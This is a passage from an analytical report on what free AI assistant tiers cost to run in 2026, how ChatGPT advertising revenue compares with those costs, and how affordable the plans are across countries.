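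Separating out free users also helps explain why two profit margins given for OpenAI differ. The 70% that Muppidi reported is what Fortune (2025) calls a "compute margin", which counts only the cost of running models for paying users. Rolfes and Sacra use a gross margin of 33% for the same year, which counts the cost of serving all users. If paying users cost $4.5 billion to serve, the compute margin for the full year was about 66%. The gap between 66% and 33% is a third of OpenAI's revenue, or a little over $4 billion, which matches Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of the cost of serving free users.

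Rolfes disagrees about the accounting and treats free use as part of the costs behind the 33% margin. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of its computing, give this view some support. Zitron found that OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion of these payments under cost of revenue in 2025 and only $527 million under sales and marketing. If free ChatGPT ran mostly on Microsoft's machines and OpenAI counted that expense as marketing, the sales and marketing figure should have been in the billions. But OpenAI has other suppliers, so free use could have run on their machines instead.

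Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* published leaked quarterly figures for OpenAI's inference spending, and The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* adds them up to $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025. That is more than OpenAI's audited cost of revenue for the full year, and more than everything it recorded as owed to Microsoft for that year, excluding research. Either OpenAI records some inference as research, or the leaked figures cover more than answering customers.

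The accounts still put an upper limit on the cost. OpenAI's cost of revenue and its sales and marketing expenses totaled $13.2 billion. If OpenAI had spent all of that on free users, and nothing on subscribers, businesses or commercials, each free user would have cost about $22 a year. The cost could be higher only if the research budget covered a large part of free use.

Anthropic's documents for its share offering are a newer source, but their figures cover too much to give a cost per free user. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, reports compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that this expense fell from 251% of revenue in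 the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in that later quarter, so a company can run a free tier without ads and still make money, at least for a quarter and with a free tier of Anthropic's size. In the third quarter the expense reached $9.863 billion, and Sacra points out that it includes more than serving customers' requests.

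OpenAI may not reveal much more if it lists its own shares. Rolfes expected in June that its filing would probably omit the cost of inference per token.

Accounts can also understate the cost of free use when chips are scarce. Friar called computing power the scarcest resource in AI and said that more of it would have brought OpenAI customers and revenue sooner. If a developer can't get enough chips, the real cost of a free answer is the income those chips could have earned from a paying customer. Sacra attributes the fall in Anthropic's margin mainly to the $5 billion of short-term computing the company had to buy at higher prices in the third quarter of 2026.

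### Cheaper answers, but more computation in each

The cost of a fixed level of ability is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

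If everyday conversation became cheaper to serve at the average rate, a service that cost $3.20 per user in one year would cost 25 cents the next and 2 cents the year after. A developer could then offer the same free tier with less income, and might change how much advertising it shows. But everyday conversations differ from test questions, and a small model that matches an older one on a science test may be worse at following a long discussion.

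Developers' total spending has gone the other way. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025. Its weekly users slightly more than doubled over roughly the same period, so inference costs per user rose by about 70%. The audited cost of revenue rose less, from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, an increase of about a fifth per user. Some of the growth came from businesses and subscribers. Even so, OpenAI didn't keep the savings from cheaper computing. This is probably because each request uses more computation now that models reason for longer before they answer, search the web, read long files and carry out tasks in many steps.

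OpenAI can choose how much computing power to give free users. Friar wrote that the company uses premium hardware to train its most advanced models and cheaper infrastructure for high-volume work. OpenAI can also send free users to a smaller model or cut short the model's reasoning. The cost of serving a free user therefore depends partly on how good the developer decides to make the free tier.

The best models get cheaper too, though more slowly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The 13-fold fall applies to people who are content with last year's ability, while those who always want the newest model get a series of smaller price cuts and tend to spend the savings on harder tasks.

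### Some subscribers also use more than they pay for

A subscriber's payments may not cover the cost of serving them. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of its inference computing. On those figures, a unit of computing used for subscribers earns about a sixth as much as a unit used for everything else. They call the numbers rough, and the share of computing depends on how fully subscribers use their allowances.

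The imbalance arises because a subscription has a fixed price while use varies enormously. Each plan gives the subscriber a stock of credits, which different models and types of token use up at different rates, but the developer shows only a meter that runs from 0 to 100%. Megalaa and colleagues measured what each plan contains by repeatedly sending requests made almost entirely of one type of token and watching how far the meter moved. SemiAnalysis had already reported in June 2026 that a subscriber on a $200 Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens.

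The $8,000 figure is based on list prices, so it overstates Anthropic's loss. If Anthropic's costs were 30% of its list prices, as OpenAI's compute margin suggests for OpenAI, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would still cost Anthropic $2,400 while paying $200. At PitchBook's estimate, that $2,400 would cover about 750 free users for a year. A flat price can work because few subscribers use the whole allowance and many leave most of it unused.

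Rolfes estimates that OpenAI spends $78 to $89 a month on each paying user and earns $33 to $40. That calculation divides nearly all of OpenAI's spending, including research and salaries, by its number of subscribers. By this estimate, OpenAI spends more than it earns, but that doesn't mean it loses money answering subscribers' questions. The compute margin suggests that revenue from OpenAI's paying customers as a group exceeds the cost of their inference.

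Both companies may therefore have at least two subsidized groups, free users and the heaviest subscribers. Megalaa and colleagues think such subsidies can make sense as a way to attract customers, which is also the usual business case for a free tier. The people who use the most computing on a $200 plan are mostly programmers and other professionals, so subsidizing them does little for people who cannot pay.

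### A useful assistant and the best assistant

For a useful assistant, one that can draft letters, explain a diagnosis or help with homework within modest limits, the first step of the access argument is true only of the total cost. Hundreds of millions of free users cost OpenAI billions of dollars a year. But the $4 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimate for 2025 comes to $80 a year for each of the roughly 50 million subscribers that TechSpot reports, or less than $7 a month. That is a substantial but not impossible share of a $20 monthly subscription, and the cost of providing a fixed standard of service is falling. The $4 billion is also more than ads were expected to bring in at first, since OpenAI projected only $2 of advertising revenue per free user for 2026. How hard it is to pay for a useful assistant depends on how many people use it and how much the developer wants to spend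 on other things, above all research.

The best assistant is much more expensive, and its cost has no obvious limit. At 30% of 2025 list prices, the heavy user from the table would cost about $51 a year in conversation, searches and pictures with the full GPT-5 model. A billion such users would cost $51 billion, roughly OpenAI's entire annualized revenue at the end of September 2026, which Dina puts at about $50 billion. An assistant that works for hours on a programming task costs many times more to run, as the $8,000 of tokens in a $200 plan shows. By the time GPT-5 is cheap enough to give to everyone, the best assistant will be a newer model that does more work on each request. A developer has to ration that newer model whether the developer's money comes from advertisers, subscribers or investors.

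## What advertising earns and which users it earns it from

Just after Cyber Monday 2026, ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, or $2.50 per weekly user. OpenAI probably spends at least twice that on answering the average free user. Ads also earn the most from people with money to spend, so they earn the least from those who cannot afford a subscription, the people the access argument is about.

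### How an ad reaches a user

OpenAI shows ads only to adults on the Free and Go plans. To identify minors, it uses the age people give and a prediction based on signals such as the account's age, when the user is usually active and what they talk about. It shows no ads in Temporary Chats or in conversations about a user's own health, and it accepts no political advertising. The original test covered only logged-in users, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. Logged-out users have no account history, so OpenAI has less information for estimating their age.

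If a conversation qualifies, a separate advertising system looks for something to show. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
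3. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant, break a policy, repeat another ad or would exceed an advertiser's budget.
4. An auction settles the placement and the price.
5. A last check drops any ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. ChatGPT shows the winning ad below its reply, with a neutral introduction that another model has written.

The conversation is the main clue to what a person might buy. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI can also use the person's rough location and type of device, and that it asks people before making their ads more personal. Whether OpenAI also uses earlier chats depends on the country and the user's settings.

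In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. In October OpenAI announced a picture ad that people see while they wait for ChatGPT to generate an image.

At launch, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. By the spring, the price had reportedly fallen to between $15 and $40, depending on the product category, and the minimum to $50,000, according to The Keyword. In May, OpenAI introduced payment by the click and Ads Manager, a website where a business of any size can set a budget and upload its own ads (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By August, advertisers could also ask the system to aim for results such as purchases, which OpenAI measures with code on the advertiser's site. By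 the end of that month, most campaigns bid for clicks or results.

An auction that accepts bids for views and bids for clicks has to put them on one scale. Online ad auctions usually do this by estimating what each bid would earn from one particular view:

expected revenue per view = bid per click × chance that this person clicks

Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 a click. If a user has a 1 in 100 chance of clicking, showing the shop's ad is worth 2 cents, which beats a rival offering $15 per thousand views (1.5 cents each). If another user clicks only once in 400 views, the same bid is worth half a cent and loses. When an advertiser bids for sales, the ad's value also depends on how likely the user is to buy. So as OpenAI moves from charging for views to charging for clicks and sales, what it earns from a user depends more on how likely that user is to spend money.

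### Growth since February 2026

| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Launch | A small group | 1 |
| Late March | $100 million | Over 600 | 1 |
| 31 August | $1 billion | Tens of thousands | Over 40 |
| 21 October | No figure | Over 100,000 | 89 |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | No figure | No figure |
| After 30 November | $3 billion | No figure | No figure |

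The March figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. The last two come from remarks by Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries for October instead of 89, but adding the 26 new countries to its September figure of 63 makes 89.

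Small advertisers account for much of this growth. In March the average advertiser was spending at a rate of roughly $170,000 a year. Dividing the $2 billion from before the holidays by 100,000 advertisers gives $20,000, though the average among current advertisers is probably higher, since OpenAI counts every business that has ever run a campaign.

The $3 billion run rate needs more caution than the earlier figures because it projects a full year from a short period around Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. The $2 billion figure from before the holidays is a better guide to an ordinary month, at least until OpenAI publishes a figure for January.

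OpenAI's actual ad revenue in 2026 will be much lower than either. If revenue grew in a straight line from each published figure to the next, and the Cyber Monday pace lasts through December, the year's total will be about $900 million. In August, Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion for the year, which is hard to reconcile with the published run rates.

OpenAI's longer-term forecast is $100 billion a year from ads by 2030. WPP Media, which buys advertising for large companies, expects *all* ads in generative AI to total $100 billion worldwide that year, according to the same Axios report, and expects Google to take a good part of it. To meet its forecast, OpenAI would need either nearly all of that market or a much bigger one.

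Advertisers disagree about how well the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results shortly before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate. OpenAI in effect replied with success stories, including an online shop that earned three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ads. At that rate, a shop profits from the ads only if it keeps more than a third of each sale after paying for the goods. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) passes on a few more, such as WeightWatchers gaining customers for 15.3% less than through its paid search ads. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show that some campaigns succeed but not how well the typical campaign does.

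OpenAI also has more ad space than it can sell. It has signed deals with two advertising-technology companies to fill the unsold space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. While space goes unsold, another free user adds revenue only if an advertiser particularly wants to reach that user.

### Revenue and cost per user

At the December rates of $2 billion to $3 billion a year, ads would earn $1.67 to $2.50 a year for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. Estimates of what a free user cost OpenAI in 2025 range from $3.20 to $6.70, and the projection for 2026 is $5 to $6.50. Ads at the December rates would therefore cover between a quarter and a half of the projected 2026 cost per free user. For 2026 as a whole, $900 million comes to about 75 cents per user, which would cover around a seventh.

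These figures don't match exactly, for several reasons:

- The 1.2 billion includes more than 50 million people who pay. Most of them see no ads, and removing them all would raise revenue per user by about 5%.
- Many free users see no ads because of their age, their country or the topic they are discussing. If ads reached only three quarters of users, $3 billion would come to $3.33 for each person who saw them. But OpenAI has to pay for the other quarter's answers as well, so the average over everyone is the right one for asking whether ads pay for the free tier.
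- Advertising revenue is not profit. OpenAI has to pay its sales staff and run the system that picks the ads.
- Ads started recently in many countries, and revenue there should grow as local businesses sign up.
- The cost for 2026 is a projection that assumes free users take the same share of computing as in 2025.

The last two could narrow the gap considerably. The number of ads needed to close it is also plausible. At the spring prices, one view earned between 1.5 and 4 cents, so earning $2.50 a year takes between 63 and 167 views, or one to three a week. Covering a cost of $5 to $6.50 would take between two and eight a week. A person who uses ChatGPT daily could easily see that many, if advertisers would buy them all at those prices.

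An ad can already cover the cost of a single conversation. At OpenAI's 2025 list prices, an ordinary short message cost about a tenth of a cent, so one ad view at 1.5 cents pays for 14 of them. An image costs about 4 cents at those prices, and a picture ad shown while the user waits could pay for a good part of that if it sells for as much as other ads. Ad revenue falls short overall because most messages carry no ad, and because some free use, such as long reasoning and web searches, costs far more than a short reply.

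The access argument therefore passes the easier of its two tests. Ads don't cover the full cost of serving the people who see them, but they bring in enough to give OpenAI a reason to offer those people more than it would if they earned it nothing. Passing the harder test, covering the full cost, could also become possible if revenue keeps doubling every few months and the cost of an answer keeps falling. OpenAI would also have to stop spending the savings on longer reasoning and better models.

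Advertising is a small part of OpenAI's business. Annualized ad revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion is 4% to 6% of the company's total annualized revenue of about $50 billion. EconoTimes gives a full-year revenue projection of about $35 billion, and $900 million in ad revenue would be under 3% of that. A full quarter at the Cyber Monday rate would bring in $750 million, or 7% of the third quarter's $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss. Ad revenue could cover the cost of free ChatGPT use long before it could cover OpenAI's research.

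### Which users the money comes from

Companies funded by advertising have published what they earn from users in different regions, and the amounts differ greatly. Meta published these figures for Facebook until the end of 2023, and Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures of things they might make or buy, was still publishing them in late 2025.

| Revenue per user in one quarter | United States and Canada | Europe | Asia-Pacific | Rest of the world |
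|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, fourth quarter of 2023 | $68.44 | $23.14 | $5.52 | $4.50 |
| Pinterest, third quarter of 2025 | $7.64 | $1.31 | Counted under rest of the world | $0.21 |

A North American user was worth 15 times as much to Facebook as a user in its poorest group of countries, and 36 times as much to Pinterest as a user outside North America and Europe. Income explains much of this, since a shop will not pay more to win a customer than it expects to earn from the sale. The gap also depends on how many local businesses advertise online and how long the company has been selling ads in a country. Pinterest's gap may be wider than Facebook's partly because Pinterest started selling ads outside rich countries much later. OpenAI is at an even earlier stage of selling ads than Pinterest.

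In its announcements, OpenAI does not break down advertising revenue by country. It says advertisers outside the United States bring in a growing share, but advertisers and the users they reach may be in different countries. A French hotel chain, for example, may well be paying to reach Americans.

To illustrate the effect on ChatGPT, suppose a tenth of its users live in the United States and Canada, and each earns OpenAI 15 times as much as a user elsewhere. An average of $2.50 a year per user then means about $15.60 from each North American and $1.04 from everyone else. With Pinterest's ratio of 36, the figures are $20 and 56 cents. At either ratio, North American free users cover a cost of $5 to $6.50 each more than twice over, while the others cover about a fifth of it or less. The example understates revenue from users in Europe, Japan and Australia, who are worth much more to advertisers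 than users in Bangladesh, so the poorest users would bring in even less than these figures suggest.

OpenAI introduced ads mainly in richer countries first, which is consistent with ads earning more there. After the United States, it added eight countries, most of them rich, and then 31 European ones in late August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Nigeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Cambodia followed only in October, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). Language, local law and the need for sales partners would also have affected the order. But a company whose main aim was to fund access for people who cannot pay would also gain from starting where ads earn the most.

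Within a country, the revenue is probably just as uneven. An OpenAI executive said 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. If all the ad revenue came from those users, each would bring in between $8 and $12.50 a year. The real split must be less extreme, since the same person may be shopping one week and not the next. Still, a student who uses ChatGPT only for algebra reveals little that advertisers can use, and many people who cannot afford $8 a month for Go are also unlikely to buy a mattress or a holiday.

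Advertising helps fund access for people who cannot pay, mainly through a cross-subsidy. Free users in rich countries who buy things, and Go subscribers who do the same, bring in more than they cost. Their surplus helps to pay for users who bring in less, and subscribers, businesses and investors cover the remaining half or more of the cost. Claude's free tier also relies on a cross-subsidy, but OpenAI can collect money from the many free users who spend money elsewhere and would never take out a subscription.

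This kind of cross-subsidy lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. If a free user in Lagos earns OpenAI 50 cents a year in advertising and costs it $5, then OpenAI has a reason, based on ad revenue alone, to offer that person a weaker service than a free user in Chicago. OpenAI has other reasons to treat them alike, such as hoping that Nigeria will become a better market and wanting to keep users from switching to Google. The same worry applies to a subscriber-funded free tier, since people in Lagos are also less likely to subscribe.

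### Whether free service improved

The clearest improvement since ads began came in the week of 10 August 2026, when OpenAI stopped limiting how many text messages people on the Free and Go plans could send (Engadget, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*). Limits on images, files and voice stayed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* describes the text allowance as unlimited for everyday chats, subject to safeguards against abuse.

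The change in the free model's quality is harder to judge. When ads started in February, free users had GPT-5.2 Instant, which FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026) described as the same base model that paying users got. By August they had only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in a newer family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), though they can ask it to think for longer before it answers. A small new model can be better than a larger old one, so the free model may well have improved. It appears to have become worse relative to what subscribers get, but the evidence that both groups started with the same base model comes from FreeAcademy, a weak source.

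At least one change, however, took a feature away from a plan with ads. On 9 September, Go subscribers lost the full version of ChatGPT's voice model and got up to three hours a day with a smaller one, according to release notes from OpenAI (2026). Plus subscribers, who pay more and see no ads, kept the full version, also for up to three hours a day.

When its ad test began, OpenAI said in general terms that ads help fund the infrastructure behind the Free and Go plans and support "higher quality free and low cost options". The timing of the August change fits that. OpenAI lifted the limits in the same week that it launched ads in five more countries, when ad revenue was approaching a rate of $1 billion a year. Ads also turn each extra message from a pure cost into a chance to show an ad that pays for 14 more. That gives a developer good reason to stop limiting messages, but also the interest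 in longer use that the loyalty argument warns about.

But OpenAI had other reasons to lift the limits. Luna is a small model and computing costs keep falling, so unlimited text may have become cheap enough to offer. At 2025 list prices, text for the heavy user in the earlier calculation, who sent 600 messages a month, cost only $1.80 a month, and most people send fewer messages. OpenAI was also competing with Google, whose Gemini app had no ads and was gaining users quickly.

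OpenAI announced the August change for Free and Go accounts as a whole. If it had instead raised free limits in each country just after ads arrived there, advertising would be the obvious cause. People in Nigeria and Bangladesh apparently got unlimited text about two months before they saw an ad. Ads in richer countries may have helped pay for it through the cross-subsidy, or advertising may have had little to do with it, and the public record is consistent with both.

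OpenAI itself ties advertising to the amount of free service in only one way, by letting free users refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages. Its list of ways to avoid ads still includes a free option with "additional limits". A free user who accepts ads therefore gets more service than one who refuses them.

This doesn't prove that ad revenue pays for the extra messages, because OpenAI sets both allowances and could make the ad-free one smaller than its costs require to discourage people from choosing it. The revenue figures suggest how large a proportionate gap would be. An average user who refuses ads costs OpenAI about $2 a year in lost revenue, or 17 cents a month. At 2025 list prices, that pays for about 160 ordinary messages a month, or five a day. OpenAI's own costs are well below its list prices, so the same money might pay for 15 or more a day. A gap of that size would mean that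 OpenAI was passing on roughly what the ads earn, and a much larger one would look like a penalty for refusing them. For an American, whose attention is worth several times the average, the proportionate gap would be several times as large.

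## What people get at each price

In December 2026, a person who pays $8 a month for ChatGPT gets more images and file uploads than a free user, but the same model and the same ads. A better model without ads costs $20 a month. That is a small expense for most Americans, but in Malawi a year's subscription would take about two fifths of an average annual income. The second step of the access argument claims that many people cannot pay, and whether that is true depends on the plan and the country.

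### The plans in December 2026

The table gives standard American prices, before tax and discounts such as Google's Black Friday offer. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* cover the plans without ads, and Google's *Get more out of Gemini* covers Gemini. Agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI has Codex for programming and Work for office tasks.

| Plan | Price a month | Models for chat | Usage | Agents | Ads |
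|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text; limits on images, files and other tools | Limited Codex and Work | Yes |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | Same text; higher limits on tools | At least as Free | Yes |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 | Higher limits | More Codex and Work | No |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Pro | Higher again | Most Codex and Work, and always-on agents | No |
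| Claude Free | $0 | Fewer than Pro | Limits every five hours and every week | No Claude Code or scheduled tasks | No |
| Claude Pro | $20, or $17 if billed annually | More models; Fable costs extra | More than Free | Claude Code, browser agent, scheduled tasks | No |
| Claude Max | $100 | Fable included, up to half the weekly limit | 5 times Pro | As Pro | No |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | As Max | 10 times Pro each week | As Pro | No |
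| Gemini, free | $0 | Google selects automatically | Basic allowance | Limited coding agent | Not yet |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 times free | Browser agent in the US and India | Not yet |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | 4 times free | More browser and coding agent use | Not yet |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 20 or 80 times free | Highest limits | Not yet |

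Free users no longer wait long for a new generation of ChatGPT, but they get its smallest model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 reached Plus and Pro subscribers on 7 October as the larger Sol model and began reaching Free and Go users the next day as Luna. (OpenAI's help page for free users still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna in December.) Free and Go users fell behind again on 23 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to Plus and the more expensive plans without giving a date for Free or Go (Schock, *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, 2026).

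Go has lost much of its original advantage over Free. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* promised ten times as many messages, uploads and images as free users got. Since August both plans have had unlimited everyday text, so, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, Go subscribers now pay mainly for images, uploads, data analysis and longer memory. Google's cheapest paid plan costs $3 less than Go and has no ads so far.

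The multiples in the table are hard to convert into a number of messages, because neither Google nor Anthropic gives a fixed number for its free plan. Both measure usage by the computing required, so a long conversation or a large file uses up the allowance faster than a short question. Someone deciding whether "4 times free" is worth $19.99 has to see how much they can do on the free plan before reaching the limit, then multiply by four.

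Plans also differ in the size of the context window, which is how much text the assistant can take into account at once. In January 2026 OpenAI listed windows of 16,000 tokens for Free, 32,000 for Go and Plus, and 128,000 for Pro. By June the free window had grown to 27,000 tokens, but OpenAI's *Pricing* put the user's share at only about 12 pages, because the system's instructions, saved memories and reasoning take up the rest. A free user with a 40-page lease would have had to enter it in parts. When a free conversation fills up, the user can continue in a new chat with a summary, which may omit an earlier instruction or the exact wording of a document.

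On their most expensive plans, developers increasingly charge for work done while the user is away. OpenAI's always-on agents, which it calls dots, each have a cloud computer and keep working on a goal between conversations. OpenAI first offered them to Pro and some business customers. Free users can try Codex and Work within tight limits, and Google has a free allowance for its coding agent, but only paying users get Claude Code. As agents improve, comparing answers will therefore show less and less of the difference between a free plan and a $200 one.

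### How much better the paid answers are

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines scores on many hard tasks into a single index. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the model for Free and Go users, scored 38. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, scored 53, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus subscribers, scored 47, six points behind Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

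Upgrading from Free to Plus added nine of the 15 points that separated the free model from the best one, while upgrading from Free to Go added none.

Those scores measure the models at their highest reasoning effort, when they spend the most time on each problem. Free users get a quick answer by default and can press a Think button for a slower one. Engadget found that using the button does not count against a separate limit. Plus subscribers have a slider with several settings. The gap between the answers people receive could be wider or narrower than nine points, depending on how often each group chooses slower answers.

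The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists scores of 61 for Astra and 52 for Luna on an earlier version of the index, a gap of nine points instead of 15. Both versions lean towards specialist work such as programming and graduate-level science, so they are a good guide to what an engineer loses by not paying but a poor one for someone who wants a letter to a landlord.

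Cost explains most of the rationing. At the prices developers pay, Astra at full effort cost $3.26 per index task and Luna cost 18 cents, so a $20 subscription would cover six tasks with Astra or 111 with Luna.

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 properly measure the gap between free and paid plans on the questions that matter most to ordinary users, such as those about health, law, schoolwork or job applications. Doing so would require putting the same questions to both plans and having experts mark the answers without knowing which plan each came from. Most medical and legal evaluations instead test a named model through the developer's programming interface, with settings that a free user may not have, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results appear.

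The closest evidence on advice compares two models that both require a subscription. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 made up far fewer facts than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported errors. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, the two had similar error rates, Schock reports. OpenAI also acknowledged that these tests don't measure how often errors occur in everyday use. So a newer paid model doesn't necessarily give better medical advice than the one before it. These results are weak evidence about Luna because OpenAI did not include it in the comparison.

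For a short, common question, the free and paid answers are probably both good enough. A smaller model is more likely to fail when the question is long or unusual, for example when someone pastes in a hospital discharge letter and a list of medicines and asks whether anything conflicts. People who cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer have more reason to ask an assistant such questions, and they are also the most likely to be using the smaller model.

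OpenAI now gives free users nearly all the text they could want, but from a weaker model than subscribers get. Anthropic and Google limit both how much free users can use and which models they can choose. Advertising may have helped OpenAI offer more free use of ChatGPT, but it has not given free users the subscribers' model.

### What a year costs in three countries

The next table compares the cost of a year on each of three plans with average national income per person, in round figures. The Indian column uses local prices and an exchange rate of ₹95 to the dollar. The Malawian column uses American prices, on the assumption that they apply there.

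| | United States | India | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income per person | $85,000 | $2,700 | $600 |
| ChatGPT Go, $8 a month | 0.1% | 1.9% (₹399) | 16% |
| Claude Pro, $20 a month | 0.3% | 9% (₹1,999, billed annually) | 40% |
| Claude's $200 plan | 2.8% | 112% (₹23,999) | 400% |

Most people earn less than the average, so these percentages understate the burden on a typical person. An American living on $15,000 a year would spend 1.6% of it on a $20-a-month plan and 16% on a $200-a-month one.

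The United Nations' Broadband Commission counts basic internet access as affordable when it costs less than 2% of average income. By that rough standard, the average American can easily afford a $20 plan, and the average Indian can just afford Go. In Malawi, a plan would have to cost less than $1 a month. Serving an average ChatGPT free user probably costs OpenAI only $5 to $6.50 this year, or about 1% of an average Malawian income, so computing costs don't put a basic assistant out of reach there. The obstacles are that no developer in the table sells such a limited plan at such a low price, and that fees would take much of a 50-cent payment.

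Local pricing has made Go more affordable in India, but the discount is far smaller than the gap in incomes. Go costs ₹399, or about $4.20, which is roughly half the American price, while average income in India is about a thirtieth of America's. OpenAI set that price in August 2025, a year before ads reached India, and it was still ₹399 when they arrived, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026). Advertising therefore cannot explain the original discount, although it may help keep the price at that level.

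Anthropic in effect converted its American price into rupees, giving Indians no discount. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Introduces Indian Prices For Claude AI Subscriptions* (2026), they pay about $21 a month for a plan that costs Americans $17. Most of the difference is tax. The Indian price of ₹1,999 includes an 18% goods and services tax, while the American price excludes sales tax. Without the tax, the Indian price would be just under $18. The ₹1,999 rate requires paying about ₹24,000 upfront for a year. Customers who pay monthly are charged ₹2,399, which over a year comes to 11% of an average income.

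Some people can afford a subscription but lack a payment method the company accepts. When Anthropic introduced rupee prices, it still accepted only cards and app store payments, not India's widely used Unified Payments Interface. OpenAI did not accept MoMo, a Vietnamese mobile wallet, until October 2026.

Step 2 of the access argument therefore holds for most people in the poorest countries at any price a developer now charges, and for most Indians at $20. It is much weaker for the United States, where most people who use ChatGPT for free could afford $8 a month but have decided it isn't worth it. Advertisers also pay more to reach these Americans than any other free users.

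### Who uses the free and paid plans

Free assistants had spread widely in poorer countries before ChatGPT showed ads there. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that use was growing faster in lower-income countries than in richer ones. Its data end in July 2025, seven months before the first ad. By February 2026 India had more than 100 million weekly users, making it ChatGPT's second-largest market, according to Free Press Journal. Subscribers, businesses and investors had paid for that growth. OpenAI's case for advertising depends on the open question of whether they would have kept paying as use rose.

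Use of Claude follows income more closely. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use of Claude per person. If that relationship held from India to the United States, an average American would use Claude about 11 times as much as an average Indian. India is still Claude's second-largest market because it has a large population and many programmers.

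Advertising does not explain the difference between the two products, since ChatGPT had no ads when the researchers collected their data. ChatGPT was much better known, and Claude appeals especially to programmers, who are concentrated in richer places. Anthropic's smaller free allowance may also contribute, but country averages cannot isolate its effect.

Within rich countries, use also varies with education. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that about a third of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, including 18% of those with a high school education or less and about half of college graduates. Price cannot explain that gap, because the free plan was open to all of them. Some people don't know what an assistant could do for them, don't trust it, or have jobs in which it is little use, and more generous free plans will not lead them to use one.

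Developers publish much less about who pays. More than 50 million people subscribe to ChatGPT, about one in 24 weekly users, but OpenAI doesn't break them down by income. The prices suggest that subscribers are better off than free users, especially outside rich countries. It isn't known how much better off they are, or how many free users would subscribe if the free plan closed.

### Two kinds of inequality

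Without advertising, poorer people may get a weaker AI assistant than richer people, or none. Advertising may fund a capable assistant for them, but only people who pay are free of advertisers' influence.

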